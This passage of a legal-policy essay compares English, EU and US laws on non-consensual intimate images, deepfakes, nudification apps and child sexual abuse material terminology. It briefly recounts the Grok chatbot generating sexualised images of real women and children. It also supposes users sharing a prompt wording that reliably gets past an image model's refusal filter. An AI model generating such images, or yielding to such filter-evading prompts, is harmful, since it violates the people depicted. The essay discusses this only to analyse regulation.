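Free speech can't fully explain these laws either, because England, which has no First Amendment, also adopted a motive clause. In 2015 Parliament made it a crime in England and Wales to disclose private sexual photographs without consent and with intent to cause distress. Drafters in both countries had an older offence to copy, since English law on malicious communications already depended on whether the sender meant to cause distress, and American harassment laws depend on intent. The clearest trace of the name "revenge porn" is the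 word "revenge" in Hawaii's statute. Elsewhere the name probably only made the angry ex-boyfriend seem the typical offender, so a motive clause looked harmless.

### Consent in English and European law

England and Wales later dropped the motive requirement, when the Online Safety Act 2023 replaced the 2015 offence with new ones in the Sexual Offences Act. Sharing an intimate photograph or film of someone without consent, and without a reasonable belief in consent, is now a crime. Doing so to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification, is a more serious offence. The 2015 law excluded pictures that became sexual only through editing, while the new offences cover anything that appears to be a photograph or film, however it was made. Complainants also receive lifelong anonymity, as in other sexual offence cases.

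A 2025 Act made it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Ministers brought the offence into force in early 2026, after the scandal over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

This is close to what McGlynn and Rackley wanted. Campaigners got the definition and classification they sought, but Parliament did not use the phrase "image-based sexual abuse". The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had recommended a consent-based offence in 2022 under the name "intimate image abuse".

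The EU's experience was almost the reverse. In May 2024 it adopted a directive on violence against women and domestic violence, a title that fits the campaigners' view of the harm. But Article 5, which deals with intimate images, is much narrower than IBSA. It obliges member states to criminalise three things:

- making images of a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities public online without that person's consent;
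- manipulating an image so that a person appears to be "engaged in sexually explicit activities", and then making it public;
- threatening either of these in order to force someone to do something, or to refrain from doing it.

Rigotti and colleagues conclude that the directive's wording on manipulated images excludes the typical product of a "nudification" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude, because someone who is merely standing naked is not engaged in a sexual activity. Critics pointed this out while the directive was still a draft, but legislators did not change the wording. The requirement that the material be "public" is also unclear. Sending a picture to a woman's colleagues might meet it, while sending it to her parents might not, even though that could harm her more.

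Article 5 also covers only sharing and threats to share, because of limits on the EU's powers rather than the name given to the harm. The EU treaties allow the EU to define crimes only in certain fields, and the European Commission relied on one of them, computer crime, for these offences. Making a fake and keeping it on one's own laptop was hard to fit into that field. Hungary, Estonia and the Czech Republic objected even to the narrower text, arguing that "computer crime" means offences that people can commit only through technology.

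The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then limited the offence to conduct "likely to cause serious harm". Rigotti and colleagues fear that victims will have to give evidence about how badly the abuse affected them, although a recital allows courts to infer the likelihood of harm from the circumstances. This threshold weakens the case that the term "revenge porn" was responsible for the motive clauses, because legislators required more than a lack of consent even when they were writing about violence against women and campaigners were pressing them to rely on consent. Member states have three years to put the directive into national law and may go beyond it.

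### Campaigners who disagree about the replacement

Critics of the term "revenge porn" disagree about what should replace it. Thompson and colleagues wrote their guide for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US group that also campaigns against pornography. They accept "image-based sexual abuse" but reject "non-consensual intimate imagery" (NCII) because of the word "intimate". They argue that intimacy means closeness, and that someone who extorts money from a woman or masturbates over her stolen picture is not being close to her. They also point out that many of the photographs used to make fakes show clothed people doing nothing sexual. This objection is weaker, because "intimate" in NCII describes the finished image, not the photograph it came from.

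Their definition of IBSA is also wider than McGlynn's. It includes assaults on a person's avatar in virtual reality, any use of images "for purposes of sexual exploitation", and AI pornography of people who do not exist, because, they argue, the models learned from pictures of real people who never agreed. A law based on this definition would regulate much more of the market for AI-made pornography than one based on McGlynn's, so people who all oppose "image-based sexual abuse" could still want different laws.

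The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative objects to "deepfake" because perpetrators coined it, and proposes "sexually explicit digital forgery" instead. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, make the same objection and add that "fake" implies a division between real and unreal images that victims do not experience, because the pictures feel real to them and the harm is real. They prefer "sexual digital forgery", which presents the image as the theft of someone's likeness and marks it as fraudulent and unlawful. However, they use "sexually explicit deepfakes" in the rest of their paper for ease of understanding.

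Their own objection to "fake" also applies to "forgery". A forgery is a false thing that passes for a genuine one, so the word stresses falsity at least as much as "fake" does. McGlynn and Toparlak also argue that making such an image is a new kind of voyeurism, which is wrong even if the maker never shows it to anyone. The word "forgery" doesn't easily support that conclusion, because a forger normally does wrong by deceiving somebody.

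C. A. Goldberg, the New York victims' rights firm where Buster works, uses both "revenge porn" and "image-based sexual abuse" on its website, because many survivors search for the older phrase when they need help. When Buster's ex-boyfriend posted naked photographs of her in 2015, "revenge porn" was the only term anyone around her used. Academics would be more likely to approve if the firm dropped it, but clients would have a harder time finding the firm. Using both terms doesn't conflict with a consent-based statute, because a website that helps survivors find a lawyer doesn't have to use the same language as the law.

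### "Digital forgery" in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

McGlynn and Toparlak attribute the term "digital forgery" to American draft legislation. It entered federal criminal law on 19 May 2025, when President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Congress used the word "Deepfakes" only in the Act's full title, where it helps to spell out the acronym.

The Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate picture of an identifiable person that someone created with software, AI or any other technological means, including by altering an authentic picture. To a reasonable person viewing it "as a whole", it must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". The open list of techniques avoids the problem in Delaware's law, so the definition covers a nude made by hand in Photoshop as well as one made by an app. But its realism test is stricter than Minnesota's, which requires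 only that a fake be realistic.

To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- it is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant intended harm, or the publication caused harm, which may be psychological, financial or reputational.

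The last element is a compromise between requiring a motive and requiring only a lack of consent. Someone who trades pictures without a grudge can be guilty if the woman depicted finds out and suffers, but not if she never learns of the picture and it does her no other damage. For real pictures, the Act replaces the first element, lack of consent, with a test of whether the defendant knew or should have known that the person expected privacy when the picture was obtained or created. That test makes little sense where no camera was present, so the drafters gave forgeries their own rule.

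Publishing either kind of image carries up to two years in prison if the person shown is an adult, and up to three if they are a minor. Threatening to publish a real image of an adult also carries up to two years, but threatening to publish a forgery carries only up to eighteen months. The separate name therefore has a small legal consequence.

The Act punishes publishing a forgery but not making one, and it does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could use the dictionary definition and find that sending a picture to one person isn't publishing it, though at least one federal court has treated sending direct messages on Twitter as publishing under a different section of the same statute. The man who posted a fake nude of a former colleague to a group chat of forty people could make that argument, but it would be weak. His caption, "made with AI", gives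 him a better argument, because a reasonable person viewing the whole post would know that the picture was not authentic.

The second half of the Act covers platforms. Websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' content had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests. After a valid request from the person shown or their authorised representative, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty as it would a rule against unfair or deceptive business practices. Email services and broadband providers are exempt.

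The Act's choice of terms has created doubt about whether platforms must remove synthetic images. The criminal part uses "intimate visual depiction" for real pictures and "digital forgery" for synthetic ones, but the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". Courts usually presume that Congress means different things by different terms, so a judge could decide that platforms have no duty to remove forgeries, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would defeat much of the purpose of a law with "Deepfakes" in its title. The same reasoning could exclude forgeries from a 2022 federal law that lets victims sue over intimate images. The reading that includes forgeries is probably better, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, and the criminal part adds "authentic" where it means only real pictures.

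Under the better reading, "intimate visual depiction" includes fakes, so the removal duty has no realism test. A victim could demand removal of a captioned or crude fake whose publisher had committed no federal crime.

### Labels and realism in the DEFIANCE Act

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would let victims sue in federal court. Its findings describe digital forgeries as "often called deepfakes" and as a form of image-based sexual abuse. They also state that the harms to victims "are not mitigated through labels" or other information showing that the depiction is fake.

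The definition only partly follows that finding. An "intimate digital forgery" must still be indistinguishable from an authentic picture when a reasonable person views it as a whole. A new clause makes labels, accompanying information and context irrelevant, even if they state or imply that the picture is not authentic. The man with the group chat could therefore no longer rely on his caption, but he could still argue that the picture was too crude to qualify. An obviously artificial nude would fall outside the definition, even though nothing in the senators' findings suggests that a crude fake is harmless.

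The word "forgery" fits the "indistinguishable from" requirement, which exempts conduct that the findings condemn, but an older statute and the First Amendment are enough to explain the requirement. Federal law on child abuse images used the phrase for computer-generated pictures before the term "digital forgery" came into use. Miers's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* points this out in comparing the two standards. Drafters who expected a First Amendment challenge had good reason to reuse wording that prosecutors knew.

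In other respects the bill is broader than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly produced a forgery if that person knew or recklessly ignored that the victim did not consent and was likely to be harmed. The victim would not have to prove any plan to share the forgery. People who solicited and received a forgery would also be liable. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and a victim would have ten years to sue.

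| Law | Conduct covered | Motive or harm required | How the fake must look |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, adults | Publishing, or threatening to | Intended or actual harm | Indistinguishable from an authentic picture |
| DEFIANCE Act (bill) | Making, sharing, soliciting and receiving, or holding with intent to share | For making alone, knowing or ignoring likely harm | Indistinguishable, whatever the label or context |
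| EU directive, Article 5 | Making public, or threatening to in order to coerce | Likely serious harm | The person appears to be engaged in sexual activity |
| England and Wales | Making, requesting, sharing or threatening to share | None for making or for basic sharing | It appears to be a photograph or film |

The House of Representatives has not voted on the bill. An earlier version stalled there after the Senate passed it in July 2024. Hilton went to the Capitol on 17 November 2026 to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026), whose headline called the measure a "deepfake porn bill". In early December, Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of legislators' positions, listed it as held at the House desk. If the House adjourns without voting, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress. Raw Story's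 *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a report that Republican leaders were blocking the bill to deny a victory to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat who may run for president in 2028. That account is second-hand, but if it is right, party rivalry has delayed the bill more than any dispute over what to call the harm.

### Free speech and the takedown duty

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2, and the National Association of Attorneys General said more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft, had endorsed it. Critics, including some campaigners for victims, focused on the removal duty. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative compared the Act unfavourably with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law under which platforms take down pirated films and music. Under the DMCA, users can contest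 a removal and false claims can bring penalties, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard.

Miers, a law professor, argues that the Act's removal process could be abused. A person who requests removal must sign the request and state a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual, but does not swear to it under penalty of perjury. The platform has two days to decide whether the request is honest. The Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith, but it faces the FTC if it leaves up an unlawful one, so deleting is safer. Miers expects this to harm sex workers, since anybody could file false claims against videos they made willingly. The Act's criminal provision may not protect them either. It excludes whatever a person has voluntarily exposed "in a public or commercial setting", and a court could read those words as referring to the body rather than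 the particular image. A performer who had sold any nude image of herself would then be unprotected.

Miers also fears for political satire, and quotes Trump telling Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Some people took this to refer to an AI video that showed him kissing Musk's feet. The criminal offence is a poor fit for that video, which showed no nudity or sexual act, would not fool a reasonable person, and concerned a public matter. The same realism test that fails victims of crude fakes protects satirists here. The removal duty is more worrying, because a platform that receives a complaint from a powerful person has little reason to check whether the content meets the definitions.

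Supporters reply that the states could not handle the problem themselves. All fifty have some law on NCII, but platforms are often based in another state or country, beyond the reach of a state prosecutor, while the FTC has wider jurisdiction. McGlynn and Toparlak respond to the free-speech argument by noting that women who are victims of sexual deepfakes, or fear becoming so, withdraw from public debate, so leaving the images up also silences people. That is a good reason to punish those who make and share the images, but a weaker defence of a takedown process with no appeal, which could itself remove women's lawful speech.

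The DEFIANCE Act avoids most of the difficulty because it targets individuals and creates no takedown duty. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, supports it in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* as a way to help victims without encouraging censorship. No court has yet settled whether the removal duty is constitutional. The Congressional Research Service thinks the state rulings on intimate images would help defend the criminal offences, but those rulings involved no comparable duty on platforms.

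### What platforms did with the new duty

Before the deadline, how quickly a fake came down depended heavily on how the victim reported it. Researchers posted 50 AI-made nudes of fictional people on X and reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks, according to Techopedia. The label mattered because federal law backed the copyright reports, while only company policy backed the rest. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) presents the result as evidence that legal pressure matters. The test covered one platform in 2024 and a small number of images, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

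The TAKE IT DOWN Act was meant to give legal backing to the second form too. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports on three checks of 16 platforms and apps between 12 and 19 May 2026. All but Apple had some way to report synthetic intimate images by the deadline, but victims had to guess what each company called these images. Bluesky listed "Adult deepfake content" under "Adult content", and Reddit offered "fake or lookalike pornography". X had an option that named the Act. Snapchat's menu included "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes" but nothing specific to fakes. Some companies required victims to have an account before they could report anything.

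A victim also has to find the form. A review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, found that search engines can push pages with these forms below ads for paid removal services, some of which don't specialise in this kind of abuse. A platform that uses the newest term in its page title may make this worse, for the same reason that C. A. Goldberg kept the old one.

On the day the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or have no process for them. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, which could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The letters suggest that the agency reads the removal duty as covering synthetic images, despite the doubt over the two terms. In June the Justice Department seized web domains that had published what it called digitally forged nudes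 of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

None of this measures how often platforms meet the 48-hour limit. Indicator checked for forms but did not file test reports. In September the FTC was still explaining, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), what to do if a platform misses the deadline. Techdirt (2026), a technology policy site that has criticised the Act, asked platforms in May to publish figures on removals. Without figures on requests, refusals and mistaken deletions, neither victims' advocates nor free-speech critics can show that they were right about the deadline.

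## "Nudification": naming the tool instead of the image

The terms "deepfake", "revenge porn" and "digital forgery" all describe a picture, so they draw attention to the person who made or shared it. "Nudification" describes something that software does. Euronews (2026) lists "undressers", "nudify tools" and "clothes removers" as similar names for apps that turn ordinary photographs into nudes. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a nudification site where the first few pictures are free, an email address is enough to register, and almost any portrait from the internet will work.

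Because "nudification" names a function, it leads people to ask who built the tool. In Stone's terms, it encourages a mechanical causal story rather than an intentional one. It also suggests a different remedy, a ban on the tool itself, since regulators can take a product off the market before anybody has used it. Until 2026, EU law contained no such ban and, according to Euronews, dealt with deepfakes indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency.

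### The Grok scandal

In January 2026 there was an outcry over sexualised images of real people, particularly women and children, that X users were making with Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the platform. An undressing app usually only makes the picture, and its user has to post it elsewhere. In this case Grok made the images, X hosted them, and Elon Musk owned both, so xAI and X could not easily blame each other.

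X announced changes to reduce the spread of fake intimate images. But they did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to a Politico report cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

Officials responded with existing laws. A cross-party group of 57 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to confirm that the AI Act banned undressing apps, according to Sumsub's *EU Lawmakers Call to Confirm Ban on AI Nudifying Apps* (2026). They asked because the Act's list of prohibited practices, which included social scoring, did not mention sexual images. In February, 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement that treated the problem as a privacy issue. The statement covered both "non-consensual intimate imagery" and "defamatory depictions", according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes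 concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*.

### How the ban got into the AI Act

In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act. Its main purpose was unrelated to sexual images, but MEPs who wanted a ban could attach one. Legislators had a strong reason to pass the package quickly because it would postpone duties due to start in August 2026. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on the bill, told Euronews that people saw a "lacuna in the law" and that the omnibus was an opportunity to address it. In late January the Commission was still only "looking into the matter".

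Member states were discussing a ban by the end of February. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland supported prohibiting AI systems that "enable the generation" of non-consensual intimate content, but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. On 18 March, two parliamentary committees adopted a joint amendment by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. According to Eunews, the amendment targeted systems "capable of altering images of real people" to make them nude or sexually explicit without those people's consent.

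Taken literally, "enable" and "capable" would cover almost any good image generator, since a model that can draw people can usually draw them naked unless something stops it. In April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, but asked legislators to make sure it spared legitimate uses. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and under the adopted text, capability alone does not put a supplier in breach.

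Both institutions used the popular word to publicize the result. The European Commission promised a ban on "nudification" apps in the full headline of *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). In *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on its vote to approve the deal, McNamara called the measure "an outright ban on AI nudification apps".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, uses the word "nudification" only in recital 11, which mentions technologies "often described as 'nudification' applications". Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties. The recitals' own term is "non-consensual intimate material", which they class as sexual violence and abuse. The ban uses neither term.

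### What the text prohibits

The new Article 5(1)(ba), which has applied since 2 December 2026, bans the supply or use of AI that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or showing such a person in sexually explicit activities, unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A companion clause covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Legislators named intimate parts separately and so avoided the gap that Rigotti and colleagues found in the 2024 directive on violence against women.

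"Realistic" has an unusual meaning here. Under Recital 12, the person's face, voice or body must appear in a "credible real-life manner", but the setting can be unreal and the body need not match the person's own. Cartoonish and physically impossible bodies are excluded. A caption or an absurd scene can make an image fail most American realism tests, but neither should matter under the European one, because a nude captioned "made with AI" still shows a credible body. A very crude fake would probably fall outside both tests. Recital 14 cites the limit to realistic images as one reason the ban interferes with free expression no more than necessary, so concern for speech explains this requirement better than any word for the harm does.

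A supplier, which the Act calls a provider, breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- making such material is the system's intended purpose;
- making it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

A user, or deployer, breaks the rule only by using a system to make the prohibited material. Since personal use doesn't make someone a deployer, the ban probably doesn't cover the man who faked a nude of a former colleague, and he could be prosecuted only under national criminal law. The ban does cover the company that supplied his app. His former colleague could complain to the authorities about the app or go to court to enforce the ban.

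Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies, but Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that it is the lower one for small and medium-sized firms. An undressing site with a turnover of €400,000 could therefore be fined at most €28,000, less than the $53,088 that the FTC can seek for one violation of the American removal rules. An order to withdraw the product would probably hurt such a business more than the fine.

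### Three hard cases

A single-purpose undressing app meets the first condition, so its filters make little difference. Its developer might add terms of use that allow customers to upload only pictures of themselves or of people who have agreed. Those terms would fall short of Recital 12, which calls for a means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person shown, because a customer can tick a box whether or not that person has agreed.

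An app that checked each person's identity and recorded their explicit consent could be legal, though most people would still call it a nudification app. But the ban does not cover an app that replaces a woman's clothes with a bikini without asking her, because the recital excludes partial nudity that leaves the intimate parts covered, even though the image may humiliate her as much as a nude one.

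A general image model is harder to judge. Suppose a model refuses requests for nudes of real people until a user finds a wording that gets past the filter. A single lapse does not put the company in breach, because the outcome has to be foreseeable and reproducible. If the wording works every time and users share it on a forum, the company has to fix it. If the ban had applied in January 2026, X's changes to Grok would have been a weak defence, because they reportedly left the same problem in another part of the product.

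The most obvious objection is that the operative text does not define "reasonable and adequate", although a very large fine may depend on it. Recital 12 partly defines the phrase by listing possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited output, including when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

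This tells engineers what kind of evidence they will need, but not how many failures in a million requests are too many. A fixed limit would have gone out of date quickly and given developers a reason to stop improving once they met it. Without one, though, a company can't know in advance whether it complies. On the day the bans took effect, the Commission also published draft guidelines on how they apply, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to comply before they have the final guidance, and even that won't bind the courts.

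The rule is also harder to apply to models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The developer could be liable if a user can switch off the filter by changing a setting, but the phrase "significant technical modification" probably protects the developer if removing the filter takes extensive retraining. Many cases will fall in between, such as a small add-on that one person trains and thousands download. Under the recital, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the system, because nobody can recall copies already on other people's computers.

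Medical tools have the clearest protection. The recital permits mammograms and anatomical simulations made with the patient's consent, or without it in an emergency when the patient can't give it. It also permits virtual fitting rooms that keep intimate parts covered. Photographers can brighten an existing nude or change its background, since the ban does not cover edits that neither expose more of the body nor alter the sexual activity shown.

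Artists have less freedom. They can make stylised nudes, or realistic nudes of people who do not exist, but a professional artist who uses AI to make a photorealistic nude of a head of state as a protest is a deployer, and the ban has no exception for satire. The AI Act's labelling rules are lighter for evidently satirical work. Legislators seem to have decided that a political purpose can justify deceiving viewers a little but can't replace the depicted person's consent.

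### Who enforces it, and against whom

On the ban's first day, the European Commission questioned Apple, Google and Meta about the spread of such apps through their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. It did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The new Article 5 applies to those who supply or use an AI system, and an app store that lists someone else's app does not clearly do either. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the ban itself. In June, a national regulator quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* said the division of work between them was not yet fully defined.

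On 4 December, Peters (2026) reported in the German technology article *Perversapps* that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still reachable. Two days is too short to judge the ban, but there are reasons to expect slow progress. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or candid images. They found 50 MEPs, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" such material.

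That total includes leftover search results for pages that may never have held an image. The audit found manipulated sexual images of eight MEPs, all women, still online. The names or portraits of 22 MEPs also appeared on "gateway" pages, next to a link to a nudifier app. These pages supply the target and the tool but host no fake images, so a law about images doesn't cover them, and the ban on AI systems may not either. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these pages. They also want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to have their own duties, with a "failure to prevent" liability on the British model. In British bribery law, for instance, a company is liable for bribes paid on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to prevent them.

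EU law sets platforms no fixed deadline for removing these images, according to the audit, while the United Kingdom now has a 48-hour limit, as the United States does. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, defended the European approach in its press release, saying that removing content after the harm, "or being transparent about it, is not nearly enough". But victims whose pictures are already online need them removed, which a ban on tools does not do.

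### The scandal, the word and the law at hand

The dates suggest that the Grok scandal mattered more than the word "nudification". Rigotti and colleagues were already writing about "nudification" apps in 2024, when legislators left the gap in the directive open and passed the AI Act without a ban. After the scandal, legislators adopted a ban in less than six months.

The ban's wording also fits the scandal better than the name "nudification" does. A nudification app ordinarily means one made to undress people, and banning systems intended for that purpose would have been enough to cover such apps. The second condition, on foreseeable outcomes and missing safeguards, extends the ban to general-purpose products like Grok. The ban also covers cloned voices and scenes invented without a source photograph, neither of which involves undressing anyone.

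Still, the scandal can't explain why the EU acted against suppliers, because after the same events British ministers activated an offence aimed at people who make such images or ask for them. The most likely reason for the difference is that each government used what was available. The UK Parliament had already passed its offence, while the EU has limited power to define crimes and had an open bill amending a law that regulates AI suppliers. The FTC likewise relied on the new removal duty when it sent warning letters to suppliers of nudification tools.

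The word probably helped most in public argument. A ban on "nudifier apps" is easier to explain to voters than a ban on reproducible outcomes without adequate safeguards. It also suited McNamara's claim, quoted by Kitson (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, that "we are stopping it at source". The word probably did not win many votes among MEPs, since few would have wanted to defend such software under any name. It may affect enforcement more. The Commission's first questions to the app stores were about "nudification" apps, and a store that searches its catalogue for products sold under that description could easily overlook an ordinary photo editor with a weak filter.

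## "Child pornography", "child sexual abuse material" and images made by AI

The EU's ban on nudification tools comes with a clause on AI that generates "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM), which older EU law called "child pornography". Child-protection groups have campaigned against the older phrase for more than a decade, and they have persuaded more police forces, treaty drafters and judges than critics of "deepfake" or "revenge porn" have. In several places the name changed while the definition stayed the same, which makes the effect of the new name easier to isolate. AI then made the new name harder to apply, because "abuse" refers to something a person did to a child, and an image generator can produce a picture of a child who does not exist.

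### Why child-protection groups dropped "pornography"

Campaigners objected to "revenge porn" because "porn" hints at consent. That objection is stronger for "child pornography", because a child can't consent. INTERPOL's *Appropriate terminology*, the police organisation's advice to national forces, adds that the word trivialises the crime. Offenders use "child porn" and "kiddy porn", and INTERPOL does not want police, judges or journalists to use the same language. Many investigators regard the pictures as forensic evidence of an assault.

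*Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (Greijer and Doek, 2025) is the standard reference on terms. It grades each term as safe to use, as needing special attention, or as one to avoid. "Child pornography" is in the last group, partly because it can make the material seem legitimate. ECPAT International, a network of groups that oppose the sexual exploitation of children, started the work in 2014, and 18 organisations adopted the first edition in Luxembourg in January 2016. More than 40 organisations worked on the second edition, which ECPAT International launched in April 2025 after consulting children and survivors in several countries.

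The guidelines recommend two replacements. "Child sexual abuse material" covers pictures that show abuse or focus on a child's genitals. "Child sexual exploitation material" is wider and includes sexualised pictures that show no abuse, such as a family photograph reposted on a site for people with a sexual interest in children. Many agencies use the two terms interchangeably.

Doek warns in the foreword that replacing established legal terms might confuse people, and even hinder efforts to protect children, unless organisations make the change together. Greijer and Doek accept that "child pornography" remains the name of a crime in many countries. Their advice is firmest for non-legal writing.

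### Who adopted the new term

In 2015 the European Parliament called for replacing the term "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material". In 2019 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child advised governments to avoid the old term as far as possible, and in 2023 the Human Rights Council removed it from the title of the UN's special rapporteur on the subject. The European Commission used the new term when it proposed a revised directive on child sexual abuse in February 2024. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted that December, refers to "child sexual abuse or child sexual exploitation material".

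In the United States, Congress adopted the term "child sexual abuse material" in 2024 when it reauthorised the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of this material from online platforms. Ten states adopted it in their own laws within two years. The Justice Department once resisted the new term but now prefers it. *UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens the Door to Child Pornography and Pedophilia* (Gennarini, 2025) reports that the department's training materials warned police that a vague new standard could create loopholes, and that the department changed its position around 2018 without explanation.

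The most important legal definitions still use the older term "child pornography". US federal law (18 U.S.C. 2256) defines it, as do the UN's Optional Protocol of 2000 on the sale of children and two Council of Europe treaties, the Budapest Convention of 2001 and the Lanzarote Convention of 2007. Ireland's main statute on the subject is the Child Trafficking and Pornography Act.

### Whether the new name changed what is punishable

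American judges have adopted the newer term "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM) without changing the law. In a footnote to *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, noted that the statute says "child pornography", cited two other appeals courts that prefer CSAM, and decided to use that term "where possible". The court still ruled that the Constitution protected a man's possession, in his own home, of images it had called "virtual" CSAM, which suggests that the word "abuse" has no legal force of its own.

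In the EU, the name and the definition changed in the same draft, but for different reasons. The Commission added "reproductions, or representations" to the existing wording on realistic images because it wanted a technology-neutral text that would cover virtual reality and deepfakes. It also extended the definition to manuals on how to abuse a child. The new name may have helped a little with the manuals, since written instructions are clearly material about abuse but not pornography.

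Gennarini, writing for the Center for Family and Human Rights, a socially conservative group that lobbies at the UN, argues that the new name has narrowed the law. In Gennarini's view, "child pornography" covers drawings, computer-made images and the pictures teenagers take of themselves, while "abuse material" leaves them out because no abuse took place. The UN cybercrime treaty appears to support this. It allows governments to limit the offence to material that shows an existing person, or to material that visually depicts abuse or exploitation, and to exempt some images that minors make of themselves. The Optional Protocol covers "any representation, by whatever means". Before the treaty, General Assembly resolutions had used the two terms side by side, a compromise Gennarini would have kept.

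The guidelines partly support this reading, since Greijer and Doek concede that "child sexual abuse material" is arguably narrower than the term it replaces. But the exemption for images of children who do not exist is older than the new name. The Lanzarote Convention, which uses "child pornography" throughout, already lets governments exempt the production and possession of such images, and only three of its 48 parties have done so. The UN treaty's exemption goes further because it also covers distribution. Even so, Gennarini's own account of the negotiations attributes the exemptions to what delegates wanted, not to the term. An Austrian delegate argued openly that teenagers in legal relationships should be able to exchange pictures. On computer-made images, Gennarini reports only rumours that EU delegates hoped the images would divert offenders from real children.

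Gennarini also quotes a sentence out of context, presenting it as an admission in the guidelines that exempting "sexting" creates loopholes. The sentence is about how hard it is to tell exploitation from a consensual relationship, and in the second edition it refers to adults who give teenagers money or goods in return for sex.

### An abuse image without an abused child

The 2025 guidelines have an entry on "digitally generated child sexual abuse material", a term that includes images made by AI. Greijer and Doek mark it as needing special attention. They accept that making such an image need not involve direct physical harm to a child, and they give five reasons for treating it as harmful anyway:

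- it can victimise children whose likeness it uses, some of them for a second time;
- offenders use it to groom children;
- it feeds offenders' fantasies and helps to maintain a market;
- it encourages tolerance of the sexualisation of children;
- it may make a viewer more likely to try to contact a child.

They also advise against "virtual child pornography", because "virtual" suggests that nothing real is at stake.

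Only the first reason concerns a child whom the image itself harms. The other four are predictions about what people will do with such images or after seeing them. Some may well be right, but American constitutional law treats them very differently from the first reason.

### Two grounds for a ban in American law

The US Supreme Court has accepted two grounds for banning sexual images, one of which is harm to a real child. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the Court let states ban the distribution of sexual pictures of children even if the pictures were not legally obscene. It reasoned that the pictures are a permanent record of abuse, that their circulation adds to the harm, and that sales give people a motive to make more. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this to possession at home.

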